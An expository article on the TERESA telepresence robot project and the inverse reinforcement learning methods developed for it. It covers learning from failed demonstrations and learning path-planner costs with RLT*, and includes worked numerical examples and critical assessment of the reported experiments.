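# Shimon Whiteson's inverse reinforcement learning from failure and socially aware robots

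## The TERESA robot and why its behaviour was learned from demonstrations

A telepresence robot is a video screen, a camera, a microphone and a loudspeaker on a wheeled base. A remote user, called the visitor, drives it around a room and talks through it to the people there. TERESA was an EU-funded research project that ran from 2013 to 2016 to build such a robot for a day centre for elderly people, so that someone too ill to travel could join in. The visitor would choose whom to talk to, and the robot would handle the approach, the distance and the position of its body. Shimon Whiteson, a machine learning researcher, coordinated the project. He also wrote two papers with Kyriacos Shiarlis and João Messias on learning from recorded examples of a task. *Inverse reinforcement learning from failure* (2016) presents a method that uses bad examples as well as good ones, and *Rapidly Exploring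 Learning Trees* (2017) presents a method that learns the costs a path planner should use.

### The project

In *On TERESA*, Whiteson told Richard Bright that the basic device is nicknamed "Skype on a stick". Unlike Skype, it lets a remote visitor move about and start conversations, but the visitor has to do a lot of steering. Robohub's *TERESA project adds a vital component to human-robot interaction* (2017), published under Whiteson's byline, explains that the visitor must manually steer through groups of people, keep a suitable distance and angle, and maintain eye contact. Someone physically in the room would do all of this without thinking.

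The consortium let elderly visitors drive the robot while chatting with their peers. Shiarlis, Messias and colleagues report in *TERESA*, the consortium's 2015 overview paper, that many drivers concentrated so hard on the controls that they seemed less available for conversation, and that steering took a lot of effort even after training. One remarked, "I can't do everything at the same time". Most of the talk was about the robot, perhaps because it was new to them. Many participants still enjoyed themselves, and some saw no difference between talking with and without the robot.

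TERESA therefore aimed to split the work between the visitor and the robot. The visitor picks a destination from a list on the screen. The robot drives there, decides whether to give way to people crossing the room, and chooses a speed that does not look dangerous. During a conversation it should lower its head when the other person sits down, and in a group it should turn to whoever is speaking.

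Fabio Disconzi's copy of the project's entry, *TERESA*, gives the dates as 1 December 2013 to 30 November 2016 and the total cost as €3,889,900, of which the EU paid €3,000,000. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, about 70% of the EU's share went to Imperial College London, the University of Twente and the University of Amsterdam, which was the formal coordinator. The other founding partners were Pablo de Olavide University in Seville, a French centre for technology that helps old people keep living at home, and Giraff Technologies, a Swedish company whose participation ended early. TERESA extended Giraff's commercial robot with laser rangefinders, a depth sensor and extra computers. Oxford also became a partner, and the University of Oxford's *TERESA Project*, a notice of Whiteson's arrival there, describes him as leading the work.

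### Why the team did not write the rules by hand

A robot that plans its own movements needs a measure of which movements are better. Ordinary motion planners minimise travel time or path length, but the shortest path across a day centre may run through a conversation. The consortium believed that social behaviour, "being so complex, cannot be easily hard-coded into the cost function", the rule a planner uses to score how undesirable each situation is. In *Acquiring Social Interaction Behaviours for Telepresence Robots via Deep Learning from Demonstration*, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2017) went further, calling it "prohibitively difficult since social norms are hard to quantify" to code such behaviour by hand. Whiteson told Bright that the right way to behave depends on what other people are doing and saying.

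In the consortium's own observations, some elderly people kept roughly the distance from each other that textbook studies of personal space predict. But people with hearing problems leaned towards their partner while talking, the partner often leaned in too, and most of them drew apart again when they stopped talking. A robot programmed to keep one fixed distance would get those conversations wrong, and hearing is only one of the personal variables that Shiarlis and colleagues found to matter.

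Still, "prohibitively difficult" is probably too strong as a general claim about hard-coding. Whiteson also told Bright that a postdoc took a few hours to code the robot to match its head height to that of the person it faces, and that this went 80% of the way to the impression of natural behaviour the team wanted. The 2017 paper reports only that its learned behaviour "performs well against" a hard-coded controller, which is a modest claim if such a controller was prohibitively difficult to build. The case for learning is stronger for the remaining 20%, which Whiteson called a massive amount of work, and for navigation, where the robot must account for many people and objects at once.

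No suitable recordings of robots in social situations were readily available to learn from, so the team made its own with Wizard of Oz experiments. The visitor watched through the robot's camera and believed the robot was driving itself, but an operator hidden in the same room was steering it towards people in another room. The twenty experiments, with more than 25 subjects, produced ten hours of sensor data and 720 trajectories. The team recorded the operator's driving, the visitor's facial expressions, an overall rating from 1 to 5, and every press of a button the visitor was meant to push whenever the robot did something unacceptable.

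### Copying actions or inferring a reward

Suppose the robot stands behind and to one side of a woman in an armchair, and has to reach a spot in front of her. A straight path would pass close to her shoulder, while a wider arc would keep clear of her most of the way but take longer.

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, which here is the robot's position and heading relative to the chair. An *action* is a movement command. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states and actions in which someone performs, or tries to perform, the task. The robot ultimately needs a *policy*, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

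Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, divide the methods for learning a policy from demonstrations into two families. Behavioural cloning fits a policy that predicts the operator's action from each recorded state. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the objective behind the actions as a *reward function*, a rule that scores states or actions, and the robot then acts to collect a high total score. Behavioural cloning is simpler because it can skip the repeated planning that IRL requires. The argument for IRL is that a reward function can still guide the robot after someone has moved an armchair, when the demonstrated actions may no longer be suitable. In one of Osa and colleagues' examples, the builders of a four-legged robot recovered a cost function for foot placement from an expert's demonstrations, which let them plan footsteps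 in the same way on different terrain.

A reward is usually a weighted sum of *features*, which are measured properties of the situation. Two features are enough for the armchair example. Progress is the number of metres gained towards the spot in one second, and intrusion is 1 for a second spent inside the woman's personal space and 0 otherwise.

reward = w₁ × progress + w₂ × intrusion

One would expect w₁ to be positive and w₂ negative. IRL has to find out by how much.

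Suppose the operator records ten drives of ten seconds each (the numbers are invented). Eight follow the arc, each gaining 4 metres with 1 second of intrusion. One goes straight, gaining 5 metres with 4 seconds of intrusion. In the last, the robot never sets off. The averages over the ten drives, 3.7 metres and 1.2 seconds, are the *feature expectations* of the demonstrations. A policy's feature expectations are the totals it would produce on average.

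*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains why these averages matter. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the expected total reward is the same weighted sum of the feature expectations, here 3.7w₁ + 1.2w₂. A policy that matches the operator's feature expectations therefore has the same expected total reward as the operator, whatever the true weights are.

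The guarantee holds only if the operator cares about nothing beyond the listed features. If the operator drives closer because the woman is hard of hearing, the two features cannot express that reason. There is also a practical objection, made by Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017) in *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that methods which imitate human paths by matching features often generalise poorly, because the feature values differ from person to person and even from run to run. In the armchair example, none of the ten drives matched both averages, 3.7 metres gained and 1.2 seconds of intrusion, so a robot that matches the averages may not reproduce any of the operator's actual habits.

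### Many rewards fit the same driving

Matching the operator's behaviour is easier than finding out what the operator wanted. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which introduced the first algorithms for the problem, treated this difficulty as a key issue. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* illustrates it with the extreme case of a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so "explains" any demonstration.

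More plausible rewards have the same problem. With w₁ set to 1, the arc scores 4 + w₂, the straight line 5 + 4w₂, and staying put 0. The arc scores highest for any w₂ between −4 and −⅓. An operator who always takes the arc might therefore mind intrusion a little (−0.5) or a lot (−3), and further drives in that room would not show which, however many there were.

The value of w₂ matters in another room, where a table blocks the arc and the robot must either squeeze past the woman's shoulder or wait. Squeezing past scores 3 if w₂ is −0.5, so the robot goes, but −7 if w₂ is −3, so the robot waits. Gleave and Toyer make the general point that some differences between rewards, such as doubling all the weights, never change the best policy, while others do, perhaps only in states that do not appear in any demonstration.

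More data of the same kind does not help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that the reward stays unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. They also found that if an agent randomises its actions in a particular way, its reward can be identified by observing it pursue that reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different rates of discounting the future. The first option is the practical one for a robot builder, who can record the operator in the cramped room as well.

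### Maximum causal entropy

Most builders have the demonstrations they have, and need some rule for choosing among the candidates. The commonest comes from Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). Entropy measures how random a probability distribution is. The older principle of maximum entropy is to choose, among all distributions that agree with the data, the most random one, since any other would build in assumptions that the data do not support. Applied to a policy π, and leaving out discounting, the rule is:

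maximise H(π) = E[ −Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

subject to μ(π) = μ(D)

H(π) is the causal entropy, the randomness of the policy's choices summed over the time steps t. E is the average over the trajectories that π produces, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy takes action aₜ in state sₜ. The second line is the feature-matching constraint, which requires the policy's feature expectations, μ(π), to equal those of the demonstrations, μ(D).

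The word "causal" means that each action may depend only on what has happened so far. The woman might stand up while the robot is passing, but the robot cannot base its route on that before it happens. The restriction also keeps the method from favouring actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes, which would be undesirable near frail people. Maximising the entropy of whole trajectories would favour such actions because it counts the randomness of the world as well as that of the policy. The two versions are equivalent when actions have fully predictable results.

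No reward appears in the two lines above. It enters through the standard technique for constrained problems, which attaches a price to each constraint. Here there is one price per feature, and the prices turn out to work as the reward weights. The algorithm finds them in a loop:

1. Compute the policy for the current weights. A backward calculation called soft value iteration scores each action by its immediate reward plus the value of what is likely to follow, and makes better actions exponentially more probable.
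2. Work out that policy's feature expectations and compare them with those of the demonstrations.
3. Raise the weight of any feature that the policy collects too little of, lower the weight of any that it collects too much of, and go back to the start.

With only three possible drives, one can follow this by hand. The weights start at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. The policy then mostly goes straight, and averages about 4.7 metres of progress and 3.2 seconds of intrusion, compared with the operator's 3.7 and 1.2. Because that is one metre and two seconds too much, a step of size 0.1 moves the weights to 0.9 and −0.2. The weights eventually settle at about 0.76 and −0.95, where the policy takes the arc eight times in ten, as the operator did. At these weights, one second inside the woman's personal space cancels about 1.25 metres of progress. The zero reward is no longer a solution, because it would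 make all three drives equally likely and match neither of the operator's averages.

The randomness also allows for the fact that people are seldom consistent. A model that assumed a perfect operator could not account for the one straight drive and the one drive that never began. Maximum causal entropy IRL treats such lapses as random mistakes, but it also learns from them. Under the weights above, squeezing past in the cramped room scores zero, the same as waiting, so the robot would do either with equal probability. The scores are equal only because the operator's two odd drives happened to include one of each. If those drives were mistakes, the robot learned its behaviour in the cramped room from mistakes.

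The TERESA team applied the method to the hidden operator's driving. On trajectories held back from training, Shiarlis and colleagues found that IRL with their chosen features stayed closer to the operator's path than a policy trained on the same data by supervised learning. To use the button presses as well, they trained a classifier to recognise the states in which visitors had objected, deliberately biased it towards false alarms, and fed its output into the IRL algorithm. The resulting policy passed through an average of 11.2 objectionable states per trajectory, about the same as the operator. The supervised policy averaged 12.2, and adding the two learned scores together gave 14.8. All three figures had standard deviations of 16 to 18, so these results are weak evidence that feeding the classifier's output into IRL avoids intrusions better than supervised learning does.

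The team needed the separate classifier because maximum causal entropy IRL treats every demonstration as something to match. A drive that made the visitor reach for the button counts as much towards the averages as a good one. *Inverse reinforcement learning from failure* starts from the same optimisation problem but treats failed demonstrations separately from successful ones.

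## Learning a reward from successful and failed demonstrations

A *failed demonstration* is one that a person has labelled as showing what the robot should not do, whether the failure was accidental or deliberate. *Inverse reinforcement learning from failure* gives two reasons to expect such demonstrations to be available. Anyone who learns a task by trial and error fails along the way, and for some tasks it may be easier to produce bad examples on purpose than good ones. For example, an operator can steer a robot too close to an armchair without any practice.

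The robot can also supply failures itself. In *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues (2018) had a simulated agent attempt parts of a task after a few human demonstrations, and used its failed attempts as further examples of what not to do.

### Learning from failures alone

The idea of learning from failure predates 2016. In *Donut as I do*, Grollman and Billard (2011) examined two methods that learn from a person's failed attempts at a task and deliberately avoid repeating the mistakes. Such methods are useful when nobody available can do the task well, because otherwise someone would have to find an expert or become one.

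In *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (2011), Grollman and Billard had a robot learn movements directly, without a reward function, by fitting a mixture of bell curves to recorded pairs of state and velocity. In each new attempt, the robot computes a velocity from its current state, moves at that velocity, and repeats until it comes to rest. From failed examples, it learned to flip a foam block onto its end and to launch a ball into a basket.

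In the donut of the title, the failure is the hole, and the robot's next attempts fall on the ring around it. In the follow-up study, *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems*, a robot learned to play ping-pong using an algorithm that makes an exact repeat of the failure unlikely but keeps new attempts similar to it. The robot became more reliable than any individual demonstrator, and it learned faster from human failures than from a random strategy. *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (2012) adds that the differences between several failed attempts can guide how the robot explores. Its experiments indicated that failures contain information about how to succeed, though in tasks with more dimensions the robot will probably need extra help from the user.

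All of this works best if the failures are near misses. According to *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), someone also has to sort them by hand into attempts that overshot the goal and attempts that undershot it. A deliberately bad drive past an armchair is not a near miss, and similar drives may all be bad too. Inverse reinforcement learning from failure (IRLF) therefore uses successes alongside failures, and the robot learns what to aim for from the successes.

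### The optimisation problem

IRLF keeps the problem of maximum causal entropy IRL for the successful demonstrations. It adds a second set of demonstrations, F, and a reward for differing from them. As Osa and colleagues and Pan and colleagues both set it out, the problem is:

maximise H(π) + w·z − (λ/2)‖w‖²

subject to μ(π, D) = μ(D)

and μ(π, F) − μ(F) = z

H(π) and μ have the same meanings as before, and D now holds only the successful demonstrations. The policy has two sets of feature expectations because the successful and failed demonstrations may start in different states. μ(π, D) is computed from the starting states of the successes, and μ(π, F) from those of the failures. The maximisation is over the policy π and two lists of numbers, w and z, each with one entry per feature.

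The first constraint is the old matching rule. The second only defines z, the gap between what the learner does and what the failures did. IRLF doesn't require a particular gap, because the builder would then have to decide in advance how much the learner should differ from the failures. Instead, it adds the term w·z to the objective. This term is the sum of each gap multiplied by its weight, and it grows as the learner moves away from the failures. Doubling w doubles the term, so on its own it could grow without limit. The penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, prevents this. The builder chooses λ, and a large λ keeps the failure weights small.

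Attaching a price to each constraint turns the problem into a reward, as it did before. Call the prices of the matching constraint v, the success weights. For the second constraint, setting the slope of the objective in z to zero makes the price equal to w, so w serves as the failure weights. Setting the slope in w to zero gives z − λw = 0, or w = z/λ. The reward for a state is then

reward = (v + w) · features

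with both sets of weights applying to the same features.

### Updating the weights

The algorithm runs the same loop as before, except that it works out the policy's feature expectations from both sets of starting states. The two sets of weights change by different rules:

v ← v + α (μ(D) − μ(π, D))

w ← (μ(π, F) − μ(F)) / λ

The algorithm updates the success weights by the old rule, in steps of size α, so they accumulate over many passes. It recomputes the failure weights on each pass from the current gap alone.

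Return to the robot approaching a woman in an armchair, with invented numbers and a change of units. Progress is now the fraction of the distance the robot covers, and intrusion is the fraction of the time it spends inside her personal space. Successful drives average (1.0, 0.2) and failed drives (1.0, 0.8). Both kinds get there, but the failed ones crowd her. All drives start from the same spot, and the learner currently averages (0.9, 0.5). With α = 0.5 and success weights that start at zero, one pass gives these weights:

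| | Progress | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Success weights, 0.5 × (successes − learner) | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| z, learner − failures | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Failure weights with λ = 1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Summed weights with λ = 1 | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| Failure weights with λ = 10 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Summed weights with λ = 10 | 0.04 | −0.18 |

With λ = 1 the reward wrongly penalises progress, even though the successful drives covered the whole distance. This happens because the learner makes slightly less progress than the failed drives did, and IRLF rewards widening that gap, although progress had nothing to do with why those drives failed. With λ = 10 the success weights dominate and both signs are right.

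The problem disappears once the learner matches the successes. Then z is (0, −0.6), so progress gets no failure weight and intrusion gets a clear penalty. This is why the algorithm starts with a large λ and lowers it on each pass. Osa and colleagues describe the aim as finding good weights for the successes first and attending to the failures afterwards. The builder sets a minimum value at which λ stops decreasing.

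IRLF compares the failed drives with a learner that is coming to imitate the successful ones, so whatever good and bad drives have in common cancels out. A cruder method would learn a reward from the failures as if they were successes and then reverse its sign. Here that would permanently penalise progress, because the failed drives made plenty of it.

### Does the problem stay convex?

*Inverse reinforcement learning from failure* describes the new formulation as "remaining convex". In a maximisation problem, this means the objective is shaped like a single hill, so an algorithm that keeps climbing will reach the top wherever it starts. Without that guarantee, two builders using the same recordings could end up with robots that behave differently.

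Causal entropy is concave, meaning it curves downwards like a hill, when the policy is written in suitable variables, and the constraints are linear in those variables. The penalty on w is also concave. The remaining term, w·z, is linear in z if w is fixed and linear in w if z is fixed. That is presumably the basis for the claim, but the problem maximises over w and z together, and w·z is not concave in the two jointly. With a single feature, w·z equals 1 when both are 1 and when both are −1, but it equals 0 halfway between those points, where a concave function would be at least 1.

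The penalty does not remove the dip. For any given z the best w is z/λ, and substituting it gives

w·z − (λ/2)‖w‖² = ‖z‖²/λ − ‖z‖²/(2λ) = ‖z‖²/(2λ)

IRLF therefore maximises H(π) + ‖z‖²/(2λ). The second term is convex and is smallest when the learner behaves exactly like the failures. Maximising a convex term is harder than minimising it because there can be more than one local maximum. When λ is large, the term curves only slightly and the curvature of the entropy can outweigh it, but when λ is small, the convex term dominates.

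Suppose some failed drives began in a corridor where no successful drive started. From there the robot can wait in a doorway or beside it. These drives failed because the robot scraped the door frame, which none of the features records. In half of them, the robot happened to wait in the doorway. If p is the learner's probability of waiting in the doorway, the objective for this choice alone is H(p) + (p − ½)²/(2λ).

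For any λ of at least 0.25, this function has one peak, at p = ½. With λ = 0.1, it has two peaks, at about 0.7% and 99.3%, and a minimum at p = ½. The updates take a learner that starts at 45% to the first peak and one that starts at 55% to the second. The second learns to block the doorway almost every time, even though the drives it learned from failed for an unrelated reason. This happens because squaring z removes its sign, so doing something more often than the failures did counts as much as doing it less often.

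In practice the successes often prevent this. If good and bad drives start from the same places, the matching constraint already fixes what the learner collects, so z can only be μ(D) − μ(F). The extra term is then constant and does not affect convexity. The claim therefore holds in that case, and can hold more widely when λ is large, but it does not hold for the formulation in general. Starting with a large λ also helps because the success weights have usually put the learner on the right side of the valley before it forms, though they cannot do this for a choice on which the successes provide no evidence.

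### Experiments, and where an advantage could come from

Shiarlis and Messias first presented IRLF with Maarten van Someren and Whiteson at a robotics workshop in July 2015. That version of *Inverse reinforcement learning from failure* reported that the method learns "faster and better" than maximum causal entropy IRL. In the 2016 paper, they compared the two methods on data from simulations and a real robot. IRLF converged faster and generalised better, especially when there were few successful demonstrations.

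The gain in speed is easy to reproduce by hand if the armchair problem is reduced to one choice, whether the robot passes through the woman's personal space or goes round it. The robot passes through in 20% of successful drives and 80% of failed ones. The learner passes through with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(v + w))), which is 50% at the start. After four iterations with α = 0.5, this probability is 38% under maximum causal entropy IRL and 30% under IRLF with λ held at 1.

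A larger step size has a similar effect, so this speedup is less impressive than it looks. With α = 1.5, maximum causal entropy IRL takes the same first step as IRLF and reaches 26% after four passes. Any comparison of speed therefore depends on how carefully the experimenters tuned the older method's step size. The failures can also have too much influence. In this example, the updates settle only if λ stays above 0.16. Below that, the learner overshoots its 20% target, which is one reason to set a floor on λ.

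Run to convergence, both methods end at 20% with the same reward. Maximum causal entropy IRL learns a weight of −1.39, while IRLF learns a success weight of −0.79 and a failure weight of −0.6, which add up to −1.39. The totals match because IRLF keeps adjusting the success weights to compensate for the failure weights until the learner matches the successes. Wherever the successful demonstrations are enough to determine a weight, the failures change how the algorithm reaches the final value but not the value itself.

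Better generalisation is the more valuable result, and it needs another explanation. One possibility is that training stops before the learner fully matches the successes. This must happen when the successes never do a certain thing, because an exact match would require its weight to fall for ever. The other is that the failures cover situations that the successes do not. In a variant of the corridor example, every failed drive from the corridor ends with the robot waiting in the doorway and is labelled a failure for that reason. The successful drives all start elsewhere, so they give no evidence about doorways. Maximum causal entropy IRL would leave the weight for waiting in doorways at zero, and the robot would block the doorway half of the time. IRLF reduces this to 34% with λ = 1 and to almost nothing with λ = 0.1.

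That would also fit the finding that IRLF helps most when good demonstrations are scarce. A few successful drives leave many situations for failures to cover, and each new success leaves fewer. For a robot builder, this suggests that deliberate failures are worth recording mainly in places, and with features, missing from the successful drives, since another hundred examples of crowding the same armchair would add little.

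The failures' contribution also depends on their average, which may conceal why they failed. *TW-CRL* (2025), which presents a later method for learning from both kinds of demonstration, criticises IRLF for not fully analysing failure patterns. Suppose the right distance for a conversation is 1.5 metres, and half of the failed drives stop at 0.5 metres and the other half at 2.5. Their average is 1.5 metres, the same as that of the successes. When the learner behaves correctly, z is zero and the failures have no effect. Grollman and Billard's method needed someone to separate the overshoots from the undershoots for much the same reason. In IRLF, the builder can avoid this problem by replacing distance with two features, one for being too close and one for being too far away, but must know beforehand what counts as either.

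## Learning a path planner's costs and running the robot among people

Maximum causal entropy IRL and IRLF both compute a new policy every time they change the weights, and a policy covers every state the robot could be in. This is quick with three possible drives, but a real room has many more states. *Learning Human-Aware Path Planning with Fully Convolutional Networks* (Pérez-Higueras, Caballero and Merino, 2018) uses a map of the 10 by 10 metres around the robot, divided into 40,000 squares, each 5 centimetres wide. Adding the robot's heading in steps of 10 degrees would give 1.44 million states. Soft value iteration sweeps over all the states many times for each new policy.

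Larger squares would reduce the work, but half-metre squares would be too coarse to show whether the robot would clear a chair or hit it. Much of the computation is also unnecessary, because a robot crossing a day centre needs only one good path from where it stands to its destination. A path planner searches only for that path, and its cost function is a reward function with the sign reversed.

### How RRT* finds a path

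RRT*, short for optimal rapidly exploring random tree, works without a grid. It starts from the robot's position and grows a tree of reachable points by repeating three steps:

1. Sample: pick a random point in the room.
2. Extend: find the tree point nearest to the sample and move from there towards it, up to a fixed distance. If nothing is in the way, add the place reached to the tree, and connect it to whichever nearby tree point gives the lowest total cost from the start.
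3. Rewire: check whether any nearby point would now be cheaper to reach through the new one. If so, replace its old connection.

The older RRT algorithm has no rewiring step. LaValle's *Rapidly exploring Random Trees (RRTs)* dates RRT to June 1998 and describes a tree that explores aggressively at first and later covers the space evenly. RRT finds a route quickly but does not favour good routes over bad ones. Rewiring adds that preference. Suppose a point beside the window costs 4.0 to reach, and the planner adds a new point that costs 2.5 to reach, with a cost of 1.0 to travel between the two. Reaching the first point through the new one costs only 3.5, so the planner switches the connection, which also lowers the cost of every point reached through the first by 0.5.

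The cost of a connection is its length multiplied by the average cost at its two ends. If the cost at each place is a weighted sum of features, the cost of a whole path ζ is too:

C(ζ) = w · f(ζ)

Here f(ζ) contains each feature's total along the path, and w contains the weights. As the tree grows, its best path approaches the lowest-cost path through the room. A moving robot has at most a few seconds to plan, so two runs from the same spot may return different paths.

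### Making the demonstrated path the cheapest

Someone still has to choose the weights. Maximum margin planning, a method first applied to route planning for outdoor robots, chooses them so that the operator's path costs less than any alternative between the same two places:

w · f(ζ_D) ≤ w · f(ζ) − L(ζ, ζ_D) for every path ζ

ζ_D is the demonstrated path. L is the margin, which grows with the difference between the two paths. A path a few centimetres from the operator's only has to cost slightly more, while one that cuts through a conversation has to cost a lot more. The method also penalises large weights (regularisation). Otherwise it could meet any margin by multiplying all the weights by ten, which would widen every gap in cost without changing which path is cheapest.

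There are infinitely many alternative paths, but the algorithm only has to check the one with the lowest cost after subtracting the margin. If the demonstrated path's cost is lower than that, it is also lower than the margin-adjusted cost of every other alternative. A planner can find this lowest-cost alternative, and the algorithm then compares its features with those of the operator's path.

A simplified example leaves out the margin and the penalty and uses two features, length and closeness to people. The operator's path has feature values (6, 1). The planner's path is shorter but passes nearer to someone, so its values are (5, 3). The weights start at (1, 0.2), and each step adds 0.1 times the difference between the planner's values and the operator's, (−1, 2).

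| Weights | Cost of the operator's path | Cost of the planner's path |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.2) | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| (0.9, 0.4) | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 5.4 | 5.8 |

After two steps, the operator's path has the lower cost. The cost of closeness has risen because the planner's path had too much of it, and the cost of length has fallen because the operator accepted a longer route. Each step shifts the cost difference by 0.5 in the operator's favour, so reaching a required margin of 1 would take two more steps.

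In a real room the planner would search again after each step and might find a third path, say one that scores (6.2, 0.5). The operator's path beats the shortcut only if the length weight is less than twice the closeness weight, and it beats the third path only if the length weight is more than two and a half times the closeness weight. No pair of positive weights meets both conditions. This can happen whenever the operator drove imperfectly or cared about something the features omit, and the method can then only look for weights that violate the margins as little as possible.

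### Joining the two in RLT*

Shiarlis and colleagues presented rapidly exploring learning trees (RLT*) at the robotics conference ICRA in May 2017. RLT* is maximum margin planning with RRT* as the planner. For each demonstration, RRT* plans a path between the operator's start and goal under the current weights. The algorithm compares the features of this path with those of the demonstrated path, adjusts the weights and plans again.

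Even fast planning takes a long time when the algorithm repeats it this often. In one comparison that used 20 demonstrations, the learner computed five plans for each demonstration on each of 100 passes, and each plan took three seconds. Computing them one after another would take more than eight hours.

RLT* therefore has a caching scheme, so that it does not have to plan from scratch on every pass. Changing the weights does not move the furniture or people in a recorded scene, so points that were free of obstacles stay free and the features along each connection keep their values. For example, a stored connection with a length of 0.5 and a closeness of 0.3 has a cost of 0.56 under the weights (1, 0.2) and 0.58 under (0.8, 0.6). Recomputing the cost takes only two multiplications and an addition. The planner still has to work out again which connections have the lowest cost, but it can skip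 the search for neighbours and the collision checks.

With RRT*, the learner depends on a planner that may miss the best path. If RRT* overlooked the shortcut in the example and returned a worse path scoring (7, 2), that path would have a cost of 7.4 under the starting weights. The operator's path, at 6.2, would already appear to have the lowest cost, so nothing would indicate that the weight on closeness was too low. Reusing the same random points could make such a mistake persist from one pass to the next.

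### Tests on simulated and recorded drives

Shiarlis and colleagues tested RLT* on simulated and real-robot data from a social navigation task, and reported that it performed better than existing methods with less computation. A team at Pablo de Olavide University in Seville, a TERESA partner, compared RLT* with its own method, RTIRL.

RTIRL learns the weights of RRT* too, but it starts from the principle of maximum entropy. It assumes that the operator chooses paths at random and prefers cheap ones:

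p(ζ) ∝ exp(−w · f(ζ))

RTIRL runs RRT* several times for each demonstration, averages the features of the resulting paths, and adjusts the weights until these averages match the operator's. Without the margin and the penalty, the step in the worked example is essentially the same as RTIRL's. The methods differ in when they stop. RTIRL stops once the averages agree, whereas RLT* also requires the demonstrated path to win by a margin.

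RTIRL's own approximation is rough. At the final weights in the example, the formula predicts that an operator with only those two paths would still take the shortcut about 40% of the time, while RRT*, given enough time, would never take it. The planner's paths vary because it runs out of time, and there is no particular reason why this variation should match that of an inconsistent operator.

The Seville team first tested whether the methods could learn from demonstrations generated with weights it had chosen itself. RRT* used these weights to produce 30 demonstration paths, each in a different part of a simulated house with one to three people. The methods learned from 20 of the paths and planned routes for the other ten, and the team repeated this with three different splits. The cost function had five features: distance to the goal, nearness to obstacles, and nearness to the front, back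 and right side of a person. The third method in the comparison was maximum margin planning on a grid of 5-centimetre squares.

| Average error | RTIRL | RLT* | Grid-based maximum margin planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 6.8% | 17.1% | 48.2% |
| Features of the planned paths | 11.3% | 22.7% | 25.3% |
| Cost of the planned paths under the true weights | 13.4% | 30.0% | 32.8% |

RTIRL did best on every measure, and its advantage over RLT* in the planned paths was statistically significant. RLT* recovered the weights much better than the grid method, but the difference between their paths was not statistically significant. Quite different weights can evidently lead to similar paths, as expected given that many rewards fit the same driving.

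These results are weaker evidence against RLT* than they look. The Seville team had to write its own version of RLT*, and because the RLT* paper did not specify a margin, the team chose the distance to the demonstrated path, capped at one metre. A different margin might have done better. The results also depended on the amount of planning. With ten half-second plans per demonstration instead of five three-second ones, RLT*'s error in the weights fell to 14.9%, while RTIRL's rose to 9.8%. The demonstrations were also artificial. An RRT* planner produced them using exactly the features that the learners had, so a perfect answer existed.

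There is no such guarantee with human operators, and RTIRL lost its lead when it learned from them. Pérez-Higueras and colleagues used 300 drives in which an expert steered a real robot around people standing still. The methods learned from 250 drives and planned paths for the remaining 50, again with three splits. RTIRL and RLT* performed very similarly, measured by the average distance between their planned paths and the expert's.

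A neural network that received none of the five features did too. It took an image of the area around the robot, with obstacles, people and the goal marked, and drew the likely path. RRT* then used the drawing as a cost function and took 70% of its random samples from the places marked on it. The other 30% came from the whole area, so the planner could still find a way through if the network was wrong. In two of the three splits, the network's paths were about as close to the expert's as those of the other methods, even though it matched the expert's feature totals less well.

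All of these comparisons test whether a planned path resembles a recorded one. They do not show whether people would react differently to a robot that took a slightly different route, or whether the expert's own route was a good one.

### The learned costs on a moving robot

The Seville team then ran a cost function learned with RTIRL on the TERESA robot. The demonstrations came from the team's laboratory and from the day centre in Troyes, France. The trial took place in a laboratory room of about 4.6 by 7.6 metres, where a motion-capture system tracked the robot and the people. RRT* replanned the path every half second. The team compared this planner with a standard navigation program that treats people as ordinary obstacles.

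In the first test, two people stood talking in the middle of the room, and each system made four runs. The standard program took the robot to within 0.42 metres of a person on average, while the learned costs kept it at least 0.79 metres away. The systems differed more in how much the robot intruded on the conversation. With the standard program, it spent about a fifth of its time within 1.2 metres of the centre of the group, but with the learned costs it never came that close. The learned costs lengthened the average path only from 5.02 to 5.45 metres and added half a second.

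When the two people were not talking to each other, the systems took similar routes, but the one using learned costs still left more room. Its closest approach was 1.08 metres, compared with 0.63 metres for the other.

The results with moving people are harder to interpret. The team had demonstrated the task only around people who stood still, and none of the features recorded people's speed. The team made one long run with each system while two people walked freely, sometimes stopping together. With the learned costs, the robot spent 0.6% of its time within 0.45 metres of the nearest person, compared with 3.2% for the standard program. But it spent more time between 0.45 and 1.2 metres away (14.3% against 10.1%), so its total time within 1.2 metres was slightly higher. With only one run per system, differences of this size could easily come from where the people happened to walk.

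The trial is good evidence that a learned cost function can steer a real robot around people standing in conversation. It is weaker evidence that learning caused the improvement, because the two systems also used different planners. A fairer comparison would have been with RRT* using weights set by hand, since even a crude penalty for driving between two people might have produced much of the same improvement. The team measured distances and times, but not whether the people in the room felt more comfortable.

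### Conversations and the trials with older people

A path planner is of limited use once the robot has arrived. During a conversation, the robot has no fixed destination and must keep adjusting its position as people shift, lean in or turn away. Shiarlis's doctoral thesis, *Detaching the strings* (2019), therefore treats path planning and local control as separate levels of the problem.

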